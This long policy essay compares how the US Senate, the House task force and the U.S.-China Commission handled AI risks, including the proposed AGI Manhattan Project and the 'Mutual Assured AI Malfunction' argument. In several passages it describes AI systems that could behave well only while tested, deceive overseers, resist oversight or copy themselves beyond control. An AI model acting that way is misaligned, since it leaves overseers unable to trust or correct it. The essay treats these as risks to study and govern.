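One argument for waiting is that lawmakers who write rules for a harm nobody has seen may guess wrong about what it will look like, and companies will then bear the cost of a law that protects nobody. Companies that have adapted to the law may then defend it to keep out newcomers, as Casado feared would happen with licensing. He also thought that attention to imagined disasters would draw money and effort away from real problems such as cyberattacks and the protection of consumers' data.

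This argument is sound for most products. Aviation became much safer because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules. This worked only because a single crash killed hundreds of people rather than millions, and the authorities could ground the remaining aircraft afterwards.

A catastrophe from AI might not meet either condition. If a system copied itself to thousands of computers around the world, investigators might learn exactly what went wrong and still be unable to stop it. Bengio accepted that reacting to technological risks after the fact often serves society well, but argued that AI was not a typical technology because even its leading developers admitted it could do extreme harm. Russell compared the risk of preparing early when it might prove unnecessary with the risk of preparing too late, which might leave "our species at a dead end".

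This reply is powerful, but it can justify too much, because anyone can imagine a disaster that would give no warning, and a lack of evidence can't count against it. Congress would need a way to tell serious dangers from fantasies. It could reasonably ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen, and for smaller signs that should appear if the account is true.

The witnesses had some evidence of this kind. Bengio cited theoretical work showing that a sufficiently capable system trained with rewards would seize the reward, and he reported that people had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 model for a few hundred dollars. But he acknowledged a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that researchers had not reproduced and studied in a laboratory.

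Kaplan proposed to narrow the gap by training harmful traits, such as deception, into models too weak to be dangerous. Researchers could then measure how the traits change as models grow, as doctors study a weakened virus. The method can't settle the question, because he also thought the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human ability. Finding those problems would require building the large models that people were worried about. His argument suited a company whose business was building them, though that doesn't make it wrong.

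It is also easier to test whether a model helps with bioweapons than whether it is misaligned. For bioweapons, testers can ask the model the questions an attacker would ask. But a system that pursued its own aims and could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over. A good result on a misalignment test is therefore weaker evidence of safety, and a task force that looks only at test results could go a long time without a warning.

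Bengio and Russell wanted to require companies to prove that their systems are safe, as drug makers must. This would give companies a strong reason to do the necessary research. However, a drug company can start with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill, and nobody has an equivalent trial for loss of control. If no proof of safety is possible yet, the requirement amounts to a ban on the most powerful systems, which Bourgon openly supported. A legislator who opposed a ban could still support narrower duties that would produce evidence, such as telling the government about the largest training runs and reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests.

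The House task force's approach is therefore defensible only if someone is collecting evidence about the danger. Congress could postpone restrictions but require developers to test their most capable models, then act on the results. If it postponed the tests too, it would be no better informed.

### The Romney framework

A bipartisan group of four other senators had already asked for much more than the roadmap did. On 16 April 2024, a month before it appeared, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent the working group's leaders a framework for reducing "extreme" risks from AI. They concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks.

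The framework would have applied only to future models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and were either general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering. President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same computing threshold for reporting. The framework would have required oversight at three stages.

| Stage | What companies would have had to do |
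|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and renters of large amounts of computing power would check their customers and report big purchases |
| Development | Developers would notify the government before training, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft |
| Release | Developers would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence, which could limit how widely they shared the model |

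Romney and his colleagues left open whether a new agency, an existing one or an interagency body should run the system. They were more specific than the working group on almost everything else, as the group's roadmap includes no licensing requirement or threshold.

This precision narrowed the list of dangers. All four risks come from people who misuse AI, so the licensing body would have considered a model that escaped its developer's control only if it was likely to cause one of those attacks. The threshold also had the same weakness as any rule based on size, but the senators called the figure an initial one, which would have let the government change it.

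In December 2024, two days after the House report appeared, the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on this approach. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired at the same time.

### Later measures on AGI and loss of control

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to the December 2023 forum than either of the 2024 reports. Its Energy Department programme would test for loss of control as well as misuse by hostile groups. The bill uses the same threshold as Romney's framework, 10^26 operations, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a covered system without complying.

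The two senators' bill also defines terms, which the roadmap had left to committees. It defines a loss-of-control scenario by how a system behaves, for example if it departs from its instructions or resists oversight. It separately defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system's attempts to deceive people about its abilities or aims. Testers can look for these behaviours without deciding whether a system has reached AGI. The bill does define artificial superintelligence, partly by whether a system could change itself in ways that escape human control.

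The bill would require the Energy Department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive. Those options include nationalisation, in which the government would take over the technology. The bill covers much of what the AGI paragraph requested, but it had two sponsors, which shows only that some senators had accepted the argument.

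Congress did pass a more modest measure. The defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, requires the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must examine how AI might develop towards AGI, what rivals are doing, and how the department should adopt and govern such systems. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

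This was the closest Congress had come to carrying out the AGI paragraph by the end of 2025. Officials have a deadline for an analysis that is to cover risks as well as military advantages. But they will study AGI as something for the armed forces to use or defend against, and the law gives the committee no power over the private companies trying to build it.

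## What danger was the Commission's AGI recommendation meant to meet?

The commissioners feared that China would build AGI before the United States did. They asked Congress to fund American development of AGI, while the senators had only asked committees to study it. The commissioners did not discuss whether AGI might also be dangerous if the United States had it.

### What the commissioners asked for

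The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It recommended that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for defence orders.

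Long contracts matter because federal agencies mostly depend on money that Congress approves one year at a time. A company that needs three years to build a data centre and its power supply takes a large risk if its customer might run out of money after the first year.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the programme to his colleagues, told Axios that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme had. Companies did do much of the work on those projects. DuPont, for example, built the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, but the government owned both the reactors and the plutonium. The commissioners did not say who would own an AGI built with public money or who would decide how to use it. They also named no budget, deadline or lead agency, and Kuiken said they had left the contracting arrangements to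 the executive branch.

A more basic problem is that the commissioners' definition of AGI sets two different standards. They described systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled competent people in every field, from tax law to chemistry, would meet the first standard but not the second. Getting from one to the other could take years and many billions of dollars, so officials running the programme would not know when they had finished.

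MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) both quoted the Commission's definition of AGI with "usurp" in place of "surpass". The published text has "surpass", so the Commission probably corrected an early copy.

### How a DX rating works

The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which the Commerce Department runs under the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) explains that companies must put certain contracts ahead of others to speed deliveries for national defence. These can include contracts between private companies, so a priority can pass from the main contractor to its suppliers.

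Under *Priorities and Allocations*, a part of the federal purchasing rules, an order rated DO goes ahead of any unrated order, and an order rated DX goes ahead of both. If a factory could finish only one large transformer this month, an AI data centre that had just placed a DX order would get it before a naval shipyard with a DO order and a shopping centre that had placed an unrated order a year ago.

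The rating changes which buyers get transformers first but doesn't increase the supply. It also helps less when many orders have it, because all DX orders rank equally. The Pentagon has kept the rating for a small number of programmes, such as the Trident and Minuteman nuclear missiles. The "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment, power lines and much else. If all of it were rated DX, a data centre and a nuclear missile programme that needed the same part would have equal claims to it. The commissioners did not discuss what the military might have to give up.

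### The danger in the Commission's text

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission did not state in the recommendation itself what danger the programme would address. The best explanation is in the opening and closing pages of the technology chapter, where the Commission argued that a lead matters most in technologies with "first mover advantages" and that the leading country would profit from it far into the century. It added that if China overcame its economic problems, its progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific, and American industries could come to rely too heavily on Chinese technology.

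The commissioners gave one fairly concrete account of how AI could weaken deterrence. China's armed forces want AI to process satellite images, signals and other intelligence faster, which could help them find American forces quickly and strike them precisely during a war over Taiwan. A Chinese leader who expected to win such a war would be more likely to start one. But an army could have the AI in this account, a tool for analysing images and signals, without having AGI.

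The chapter's section on AI is more than 25 pages long and does not mention AGI. The commissioners introduced the term only in the recommendation.

The commissioners did not mention misalignment or loss of control either, though they described some possible accidents. China's armed forces lack data from real wars, so a model trained to advise their commanders might misjudge a battle. An enemy might also "poison" the data a model learns from. The commissioners presented these faults as reasons why Chinese leaders might hesitate to rely on AI for important military decisions. The same faults could affect an American system. The United States has fought more recently than China, but not against an enemy like China.

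The Commission's mandate explains why it ignored American lending software. It explains less well why the AGI recommendation lacked safety conditions, because the commissioners were proposing an American programme and could have attached conditions to it. For example, they could have asked for tests at each stage of development, or for a way to halt the work if a system began to deceive its operators.

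### Can anyone build AGI, and would the first to do so win?

The commissioners did not set out their argument step by step, but the recommendation depends on four claims:

1. Someone can build AGI, and soon enough to justify a crash programme.
2. The first country to build it will gain an advantage that others cannot quickly undo.
3. China is trying to get there first.
4. The United States should respond by racing.

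The commissioners gave no evidence that AGI was achievable, and did not estimate when it might arrive or what it would cost. Kuiken told Axios only that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". Models have improved greatly since 2024, so the claim that AGI is achievable looks stronger now than it did then. But under the commissioners' definition, AGI must be superior at every task, which is a very high standard.

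The comparison with the atomic bomb is weak on this point. When the Manhattan Project began in 1942, physicists had already split uranium atoms and could estimate how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AGI. A large programme might still speed up the work, but Congress would be paying for something whose design and cost nobody knows.

The history of the bomb also casts doubt on the claim that being first is decisive. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945 and held a monopoly until 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested its own. China followed in 1964 through a national programme, Project 596, which the commissioners cited as an early example of Chinese determination.

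AGI might be different because it could help improve itself. If one country had thousands of copies of a system that could do AI research as well as the best scientists, it might use them to build a better system, then use that one to build another. A lead of a few months could then grow, whereas a lead in bomb-making shrank. This is the best argument for a decisive advantage, and the commissioners did not make it. Making it would also have led them to the problem of control, since people would find it harder to check new systems that other systems were designing at great speed.

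A country still has to put an invention to use before it gains much from it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited research on a "diffusion deficit" in China, which struggles to spread AI advances through its universities and industries. A country that built AGI second but adopted it faster might gain more than the country that built it first.

### Was China racing to AGI?

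On the day the report appeared, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the American military. His claim matters because the United States can only be in a race with China if China is also racing.

The chapter has plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Very little of it is about anything resembling AGI.

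| Evidence in the chapter | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030 | A broad ambition that covers the whole field |
| The "AI+" initiative of 2024 | A wish to modernise existing industries |
| About 50 companies building AI models by June 2024 | A crowded market, with scarce computing power spread among many firms |
| A target of raising national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025 | Investment in equipment with many uses |
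| At least $34.6 billion for data centres, mostly in western provinces, about $6.2 billion of it from the government | A plan to use cheap land and energy, and to spread development |
| 119 AI contracts among almost 2,000 that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020 | Interest in drones, surveillance and maintenance before ChatGPT existed |

Some of this evidence counts against a Chinese crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which concentrated scarce people and materials on one goal. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, complained in July 2024 that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Two analysts whom the commissioners quoted thought that Chinese companies mostly could not gather as many advanced chips as their American rivals.

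The journalist Garrison Lovely sharply criticized the report the day it came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He had hoped to find the best evidence for Helberg's claim, but found mostly descriptions of China's industrial policy. Lovely did not rule out that China was pursuing AGI, but he argued that a commission with a research staff and classified briefings would have included good evidence if it had any it could publish.

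Lovely also compared the report with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had far more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped justify a large military build-up, but new intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles. The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that the fear of a Chinese AGI programme was also mistaken.

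His other complaint was about technical errors, which the report does contain. The commissioners referred to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". They also wrote that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text", which makes little sense. These mistakes don't change the argument about China, but they suggest that few AI specialists had read the drafts, even though the report's leading recommendation was about AI.

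The 2017 plan is weak evidence for either side. It came out five years before ChatGPT, and governments don't always publish their real aims. Lovely pointed out that the plan's target for the size of China's AI industry looked like ordinary industrial growth, but Chinese leaders could have changed their minds by 2024, as many people in the field had.

Some Chinese companies had named AGI as their goal, but the government's priorities looked different. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, stated that goal before the Commission published its report, and Alibaba's chief executive did so in February 2025. In August 2025 the government published a detailed "AI+" plan that aimed for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Meeting these targets does not require AGI. Helberg's claim was therefore partly right about some companies, but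 there was still little public evidence of a state programme on the model of the Manhattan Project.

Kuiken offered a different defence that did not depend on proof of a Chinese programme. He told Axios he had urged his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, two months after the report. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models on several tests and surprised many people who had thought China was further behind.

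This is an argument for acting early against a danger that might give no warning. Bengio and Russell had made much the same argument about loss of control. The commissioners accepted this reasoning about a Chinese lead but did not apply it to dangers from the technology itself. R1 is better evidence for Kuiken's point about surprise than for the programme he proposed, since DeepSeek was a private company that had spent far less than its American rivals.

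### Does the United States have to race?

Racing would be only one of several possible responses even if AGI is achievable, China is trying to build it, and the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage. The United States could also slow China by restricting its access to chips, protect American models from theft, or negotiate limits that both countries could verify. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair in 2025, told Axios that the news about DeepSeek was "really quite helpful" because the Trump administration was considering tighter export controls.

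An open American race to AGI may persuade China to try harder, a risk that these measures mostly avoid. The Commission's history of Chinese AI policy includes an example. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google, beat China's best player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into a space race. China's government published its national AI plan two months later. If losing at a board game could prompt that response, a public American programme to build AGI first might prompt a stronger one.

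The Chinese government noticed the proposal. China Daily (2024), a state newspaper, reported it alongside the Commission's trade proposals, with a summary citing experts who said the document made Washington look weak and defensive. That claim is propaganda and does not show what Chinese officials decided. But people in China also read recommendations addressed to Congress, and the commissioners did not consider how they might respond.

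In February 2025, Axios asked the two commissioners how they had weighed the fear that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the technology, adding, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said the country would have to confront them.

His answer is persuasive about misuse. A government accountable to voters and courts is less likely to use AGI to spy on its own people or threaten its neighbours, though it might still do both. But his answer does not help with loss of control, because democracy would offer little protection if an American laboratory built an AGI that ignored its instructions.

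Asked about regulation, Schriver said he did not think the administration was "completely allergic" to it, and that the lack of it did not concern him yet. He worried more that the United States would be "asleep at the switch" while China moved ahead. Both men treated safety as something to deal with during the race or after it, which assumes there will be time to do so.

The commissioners could have made a better case on safety. If the United States were a year ahead of China, rather than a month, it could spend six months testing a dangerous system and still release it first. But this argument supports a programme that plans to slow down near the end, and the commissioners asked for contracts "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Those terms would give a company no reason to pause for six months of testing.

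### Would rivals let America win?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such a programme could also lead to an attack on the United States. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and had contracts with the American military. They did not oppose competing with China, and in January Wang had paid for a newspaper advertisement in which he told President Trump that America must win the AI war.

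In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang began with how China would view a race to build AI far beyond human ability. If the American project succeeded, the United States might be able to dominate China permanently. If it went wrong, people might lose control of a system that threatened everyone, including China. China's leaders would have reason to fear both outcomes, so they would be unlikely to do nothing.

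Without starting a war, they could steal the project's methods, hack into a training run and quietly corrupt it, or damage a power station that supplied a data centre. If all this failed, a desperate government might fire missiles at the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought that the United States would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project. They called the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

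They criticised the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. The original project hid its work from Germany and Japan, though not from Soviet spies. An AGI project would probably need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph, and a workforce that rivals could infiltrate. A large, concentrated effort would therefore reveal what the United States was doing and give its rivals a target.

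The argument depends on rivals being able to see how close a project is to success. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a data centre training an ordinary chatbot looks much like one training an AGI, and a sudden improvement in methods might leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. A government that can't tell the difference might attack too early, wait too long, or be too frightened of American retaliation to attack at all. Mutual sabotage could therefore be much less stable than nuclear deterrence, which itself came close to failing more than once.

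The Commission's proposal is still flawed despite these doubts. Even a small chance that China would respond with sabotage is a serious drawback for a programme meant to make the United States safer, and the commissioners did not take it into account. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to compete by other means, such as making more chips at home, adopting AI in the armed forces, and keeping dangerous models and chips away from terrorists.

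### What followed

By the end of 2025, Congress had not created an AGI programme. That December, it required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee, which will study AGI but has no mandate to build it.

The commissioners moved on to other subjects. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2025) lists hearings on China's ambitions in space, its energy problems, and the supply chains the United States depends on. The AGI programme was not among that year's leading recommendations, but they did include a race in another technology, with the commissioners asking Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. That goal is narrower than the AGI one and easier to judge, because it names particular uses for quantum computers, such as breaking codes and discovering drugs. The Commission's 2026 report, due by 1 December, had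 not appeared by early October.

The closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and assigned it to the Energy Department, which inherited the wartime project's laboratories. The order directs the department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a single platform, where researchers can train AI models and use AI agents to test ideas and automate experiments. In December, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements to take part.

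Like the Commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission is a large national effort with private partners, and the order describes AI as a race for global technological dominance. But the Mission's goal is faster scientific discovery in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. The order does not direct anyone to build AGI or give the AI industry a DX rating. An executive order can't provide new money, so the scale of the work depends on what Congress appropriates.

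The two governments have meanwhile kept talking about AI. At their first official meeting on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans complained about China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the talks modest. The most significant was an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 not to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

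That agreement came three days before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its report. The commissioners had used China's silence on the same question as evidence that it would not accept limits on military AI. The Commission had stopped updating the text on 11 October, so the commissioners could not have known about the agreement. Still, the agreement weakened their case that talks with China were only for show.

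Trump and Xi went further in September 2026. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November. According to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

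An incident channel would help with a danger that the commissioners left out of their recommendation. If an American AI system escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese banks, Chinese officials might reasonably take this for a deliberate attack. A quick message from Washington could help prevent retaliation. The channel would not stop either country from racing, and its value depends on whether a government would admit to such a failure while it was still happening.

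## Which risks did each document leave out, and why?

The commissioners asked Congress to fund AGI without discussing how people would control it. A group may leave out a risk because it never thought of it, decided not to include it, or considered it somebody else's job. To find the gaps in all three documents, readers need to compare them with a list of risks written by someone outside the three groups.

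### An outside list

The most useful list of AI risks from 2024 is in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The British government published it on 17 May, two days after the Senate roadmap, so the senators could not have used it, but the commissioners and the House task force had months to read it. Governments had agreed to produce the report at the AI Safety Summit in Britain the previous November. Yoshua Bengio, who had warned the senators about loss of control, chaired the group of 75 experts, which included advisers nominated by 30 countries, among them the United States and China.

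Bengio's group sorted risks into three categories. "Malicious use" covers deliberate harm, such as using AI to fake images or design a pathogen. "Malfunctions" covers unintended harm from AI systems, from a faulty medical program to a system that escapes human control. "Systemic risks" arise from how widely society uses AI and who supplies it, and include job losses and dependence on a few companies.

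The 2026 edition, published that February as the *International AI Safety Report*, keeps the three headings but has fewer risks under them. Discrimination, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have sections of their own, because the report is now limited to risks that emerge from the most capable systems. It adds a section on human autonomy, which people might lose if they come to rely on AI for their decisions. The narrower scope did not reduce the harm from the omitted risks, such as biased software turning down an American for a flat.

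The table below uses the 13 risks in the interim report, but replaces copyright disputes with the pressure on competitors to neglect safety, which Bengio's group treated as a factor that makes other risks worse. "Action" means that a group named the risk and asked for a response, even if only a study. The House column is based on the task force's headings, findings, recommendations and appendices, so a passing remark elsewhere in a chapter would not change it. The Commission's column covers only its chapter on emerging technologies.

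| Risk | Senate roadmap | House report | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | | | |
| Fraud and fake sexual images | Action | Action | Absent |
| Propaganda and election interference | Action | Named only | Named only |
| Cyberattacks by or against AI systems | Action | Action | Named only |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Action | Action | Absent |
| **Malfunctions** | | | |
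| Unreliable systems | Action | Action | Named only |
| Discrimination | Action | Action | Absent |
| Loss of control | Named only, as "doomsday scenarios" | Absent | Absent |
| **Systemic risks** | | | |
| Job losses | Action | Action | Absent |
| Poorer countries fall behind | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dependence on a few AI companies | Action | Action | Named only |
| Heavy energy use | Action | Action | Named only |
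| Loss of privacy | Action | Action | Action, for genetic data only |
| **Pressure that worsens other risks** | | | |
| Competitors neglect safety to stay ahead | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Senate column overstates the document's coverage because it counts a request to "explore" the same as a request for a law. Its entry for loss of control is also generous, since a doomsday scenario could equally be a deliberate nuclear war.

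### Racing and the rest of the world

None of the three groups asked Congress to address the danger that competitors will neglect safety to stay ahead. This danger is the clearest example of structural risk, and the idea was not obscure in 2024. The senators and the House task force wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and the commissioners wanted a race. Warning about this danger would have cast doubt on the goal they shared most fully.

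The technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) report nevertheless includes some evidence that competition can make companies rush. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot with prerecorded examples instead of a live demonstration, and many observers considered the event a flop. Baidu had probably rushed because it was behind. The event damaged only Baidu's reputation, but a company in the same position could also rush a safety test.

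The commissioners also quoted Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher, who said that Chinese policy experts wanted to keep humans "in the loop" and limit AI in nuclear weapon systems for safety reasons. The commissioners used this as evidence of how far China's armed forces would trust AI. It also suggests that the United States and China had at least one fear in common, which is a starting point for an agreement to slow down in some areas.

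The risk that poorer countries will fall behind is missing because all three groups were advising Congress on American policy, and members of Congress answer to American voters. The senators did worry about a divide inside the United States, and wanted all 50 states to be able to take part in AI research through a shared national pool of computing power and data. The commissioners discussed poorer countries as markets. For example, they cited 12 clusters of Huawei data centres in Mexico and South America as a sign of how far Chinese cloud companies had spread.

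### Domestic harms in the Commission's chapter

The commissioners came closest to protecting Americans from a domestic harm in their biotechnology section. They reported that BGI, a Chinese genetics company, had supplied 35 million COVID-19 tests to users in the United States by August 2020. National security experts feared that companies like BGI could pass Americans' health data to China. The commissioners connected this to AI because large genetic datasets can help train models that speed up drug discovery.

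The commissioners' proposal to require government approval of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology would cover companies that evaluate genetic data, including those that trace a customer's ancestry. In March 2025 the American ancestry-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy, and millions of customers did not know who would buy their genetic data. The commissioners had mentioned 23andMe in a footnote because a Chinese company had bought a small stake in it. If an American insurer had bought the data, the customers would have lost some privacy, and the proposed rule would not have helped them because it would apply only where a Chinese firm or person was involved.

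The chapter also leaves out the danger of AI-designed pathogens. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that genetics and synthetic biology could produce more virulent pathogens, perhaps one day capable of targeting people with shared genetic traits. Six pages later, it described how AI was speeding up research in nearly every area of biology, but it never connected the two points. The chapter covers AI and biotechnology in separate parts, so a danger that involves both had no obvious place. The biotechnology section does include a box on AI, but it is about China's advantage in data.

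### What the House task force set aside

The House task force was the most open about what it left out. Appendix IV of its report lists 15 areas for future exploration, including election integrity, export controls, critical infrastructure and biotechnology. The task force disclosed that it left these topics out deliberately, so the absence of a chapter on elections does not mean it thought elections were safe.

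Lack of time probably explains some of these gaps. DLA Piper notes that the House leaders launched the task force in February 2024, so its members had about ten months before that Congress ended. The senators had also covered all four of these subjects in May. They had been fairly firm on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, asking committees to "develop legislation" to advance standards for the use of AI.

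AGI is not on the task force's list. This omission is more significant than the lack of a chapter, because adding a line to an appendix takes almost no effort and commits nobody to a view on whether AGI is possible. The senators had also already shown how to ask for more study. Nor did the task force need a special category for AGI. One of the general principles in Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* is "Protect Against AI Risks and Harms", which is broad enough to include almost any risk.

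The task force's leaders knew about the subject, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the omission. In May 2023 its co-chair, Ted Lieu, had signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jay Obernolte, the chair, has a master's degree in AI and had said in interviews that he was not worried about an army of evil robots. The task force did not say whether its members had discussed AGI and dropped it, or had never proposed it for the report.

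### Deliberate exclusion and silence

The evidence that the omissions were deliberate is stronger for the task force, which named its 15 omissions itself. The senators did not name theirs, but several witnesses had told them about loss of control before they left it out of their requests. They may have meant the capabilities-based regime to cover that danger, but a committee would have to know about the forum to understand this.

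The commissioners sometimes acknowledged the limits of their report. They wrote that a full analysis of the Commerce Department's September 2024 export controls on quantum technology was "beyond the scope" of the report, partly because the rules had come out so late. They also warned that their figures on Chinese military contracts were old and incomplete. They gave no such notice about the dangers of AGI. Since they acknowledged other limits, they probably either did not regard control of AGI as part of the subject or did not think of it while writing.

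Leaving out a risk without saying so can also be reasonable. A report on China does not need to say that it leaves out American landlords. But when a group recommends something and leaves out an obvious danger of doing it, readers should expect the group to say so, because they may otherwise assume that it checked for that danger.

### Party politics and committee boundaries

The most directly supported explanation for the omissions is that the parties needed to agree. In its roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group wrote that it had identified "areas of consensus" that merited bipartisan consideration. It mostly left the disagreements revealed in the forums to the summaries at the back. DLA Piper likewise described the House report as "consensus-driven".

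The evidence that party politics was the main cause is mixed. Some topics that divide Republicans and Democrats were missing or weak. The senators wrote cautiously about unequal results for different groups, and the House task force postponed election integrity in a presidential election year. But the task force also wrote a full chapter on civil rights, so a divisive topic could still be included if enough members insisted on it.

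Party politics explains the omission of loss of control less well. Republicans and Democrats had worked together on Romney's framework for extreme risks, and would do so again on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Some of the strongest resistance to such measures came from Democrats. In August 2024, task force members Anna Eshoo and Ami Bera joined six other California Democrats in Congress in asking the state's governor to veto SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. The eight members' objections included the lack of federal guidance on how to test for such harms. The governor vetoed the bill in September. The task force's Democrats, who included Lieu, Eshoo and Bera, might have struggled to agree even among themselves on a chapter about catastrophic harm.

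Committee boundaries may also explain some omissions, since committees guard their subjects and a working group has no power over them. The Senate roadmap directs almost every request to "the relevant committees". A risk that already belongs to a committee is easy to pass on. For example, the House task force could leave autonomous weapons to the Armed Services Committee.

Committee boundaries alone do not explain Appendix IV. The task force may have postponed export controls and federal elections because the House already had committees responsible for them, Foreign Affairs and House Administration. But healthcare and finance had committees too, and the task force gave them chapters. Boundaries explain more about how loss of control was handled. A system that nobody can switch off is partly a matter for the committees on commerce, science, the armed forces and homeland security, so each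 can expect another to deal with it. The senators had formed their group because AI did not fit within any one committee, but they then sent the problem back to the committees without saying which one should handle loss of control.

### Mandate and witnesses

The Commission's mandate explains why it left out most of the missing risks. Job losses in an Ohio warehouse, for example, fall outside that mandate unless China is involved. Similarly, the chapter discusses Americans' privacy only where a Chinese company might take their data. But the mandate does not explain why the AGI recommendation included no safety conditions.

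The choice of witnesses helps explain that. The commissioners based the chapter partly on a hearing on 1 February 2024, whose record is USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Jacob Helberg, who later told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, gave an opening statement. The witnesses quoted in the chapter include specialists in Chinese research funding, online influence campaigns, quantum technology and biotechnology, who had no particular reason to bring up misaligned AI. The commissioners added AGI only in the recommendation, so they may never have put the idea to a specialist in public.

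The Senate, by contrast, heard from well-qualified witnesses on a danger that its recommendations left out. Besides inviting Bengio, Stuart Russell and Malo Bourgon to the forum on risk, the senators invited Max Tegmark to the forum on innovation. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The senators also heard from Rocco Casagrande, whose company, Gryphon Scientific, worked on biological threats. The recommendations included a request on Casagrande's subject but not on Tegmark's.

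Witnesses may also have made some positions look extreme. Bourgon proposed an international ban on smarter-than-human AI, while Martin Casado dismissed the danger altogether. A senator who heard both and wanted a compromise could easily have settled on more research, which nobody in the room opposed.

### Lobbying and scientific uncertainty

AI companies had the access and the motive to keep strict safety rules out of the documents. Of the 31 people the senators listed for the first forum, 15 worked for technology companies. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the chief executive of IBM, who had attended the first forum, was among those who praised the Senate roadmap.

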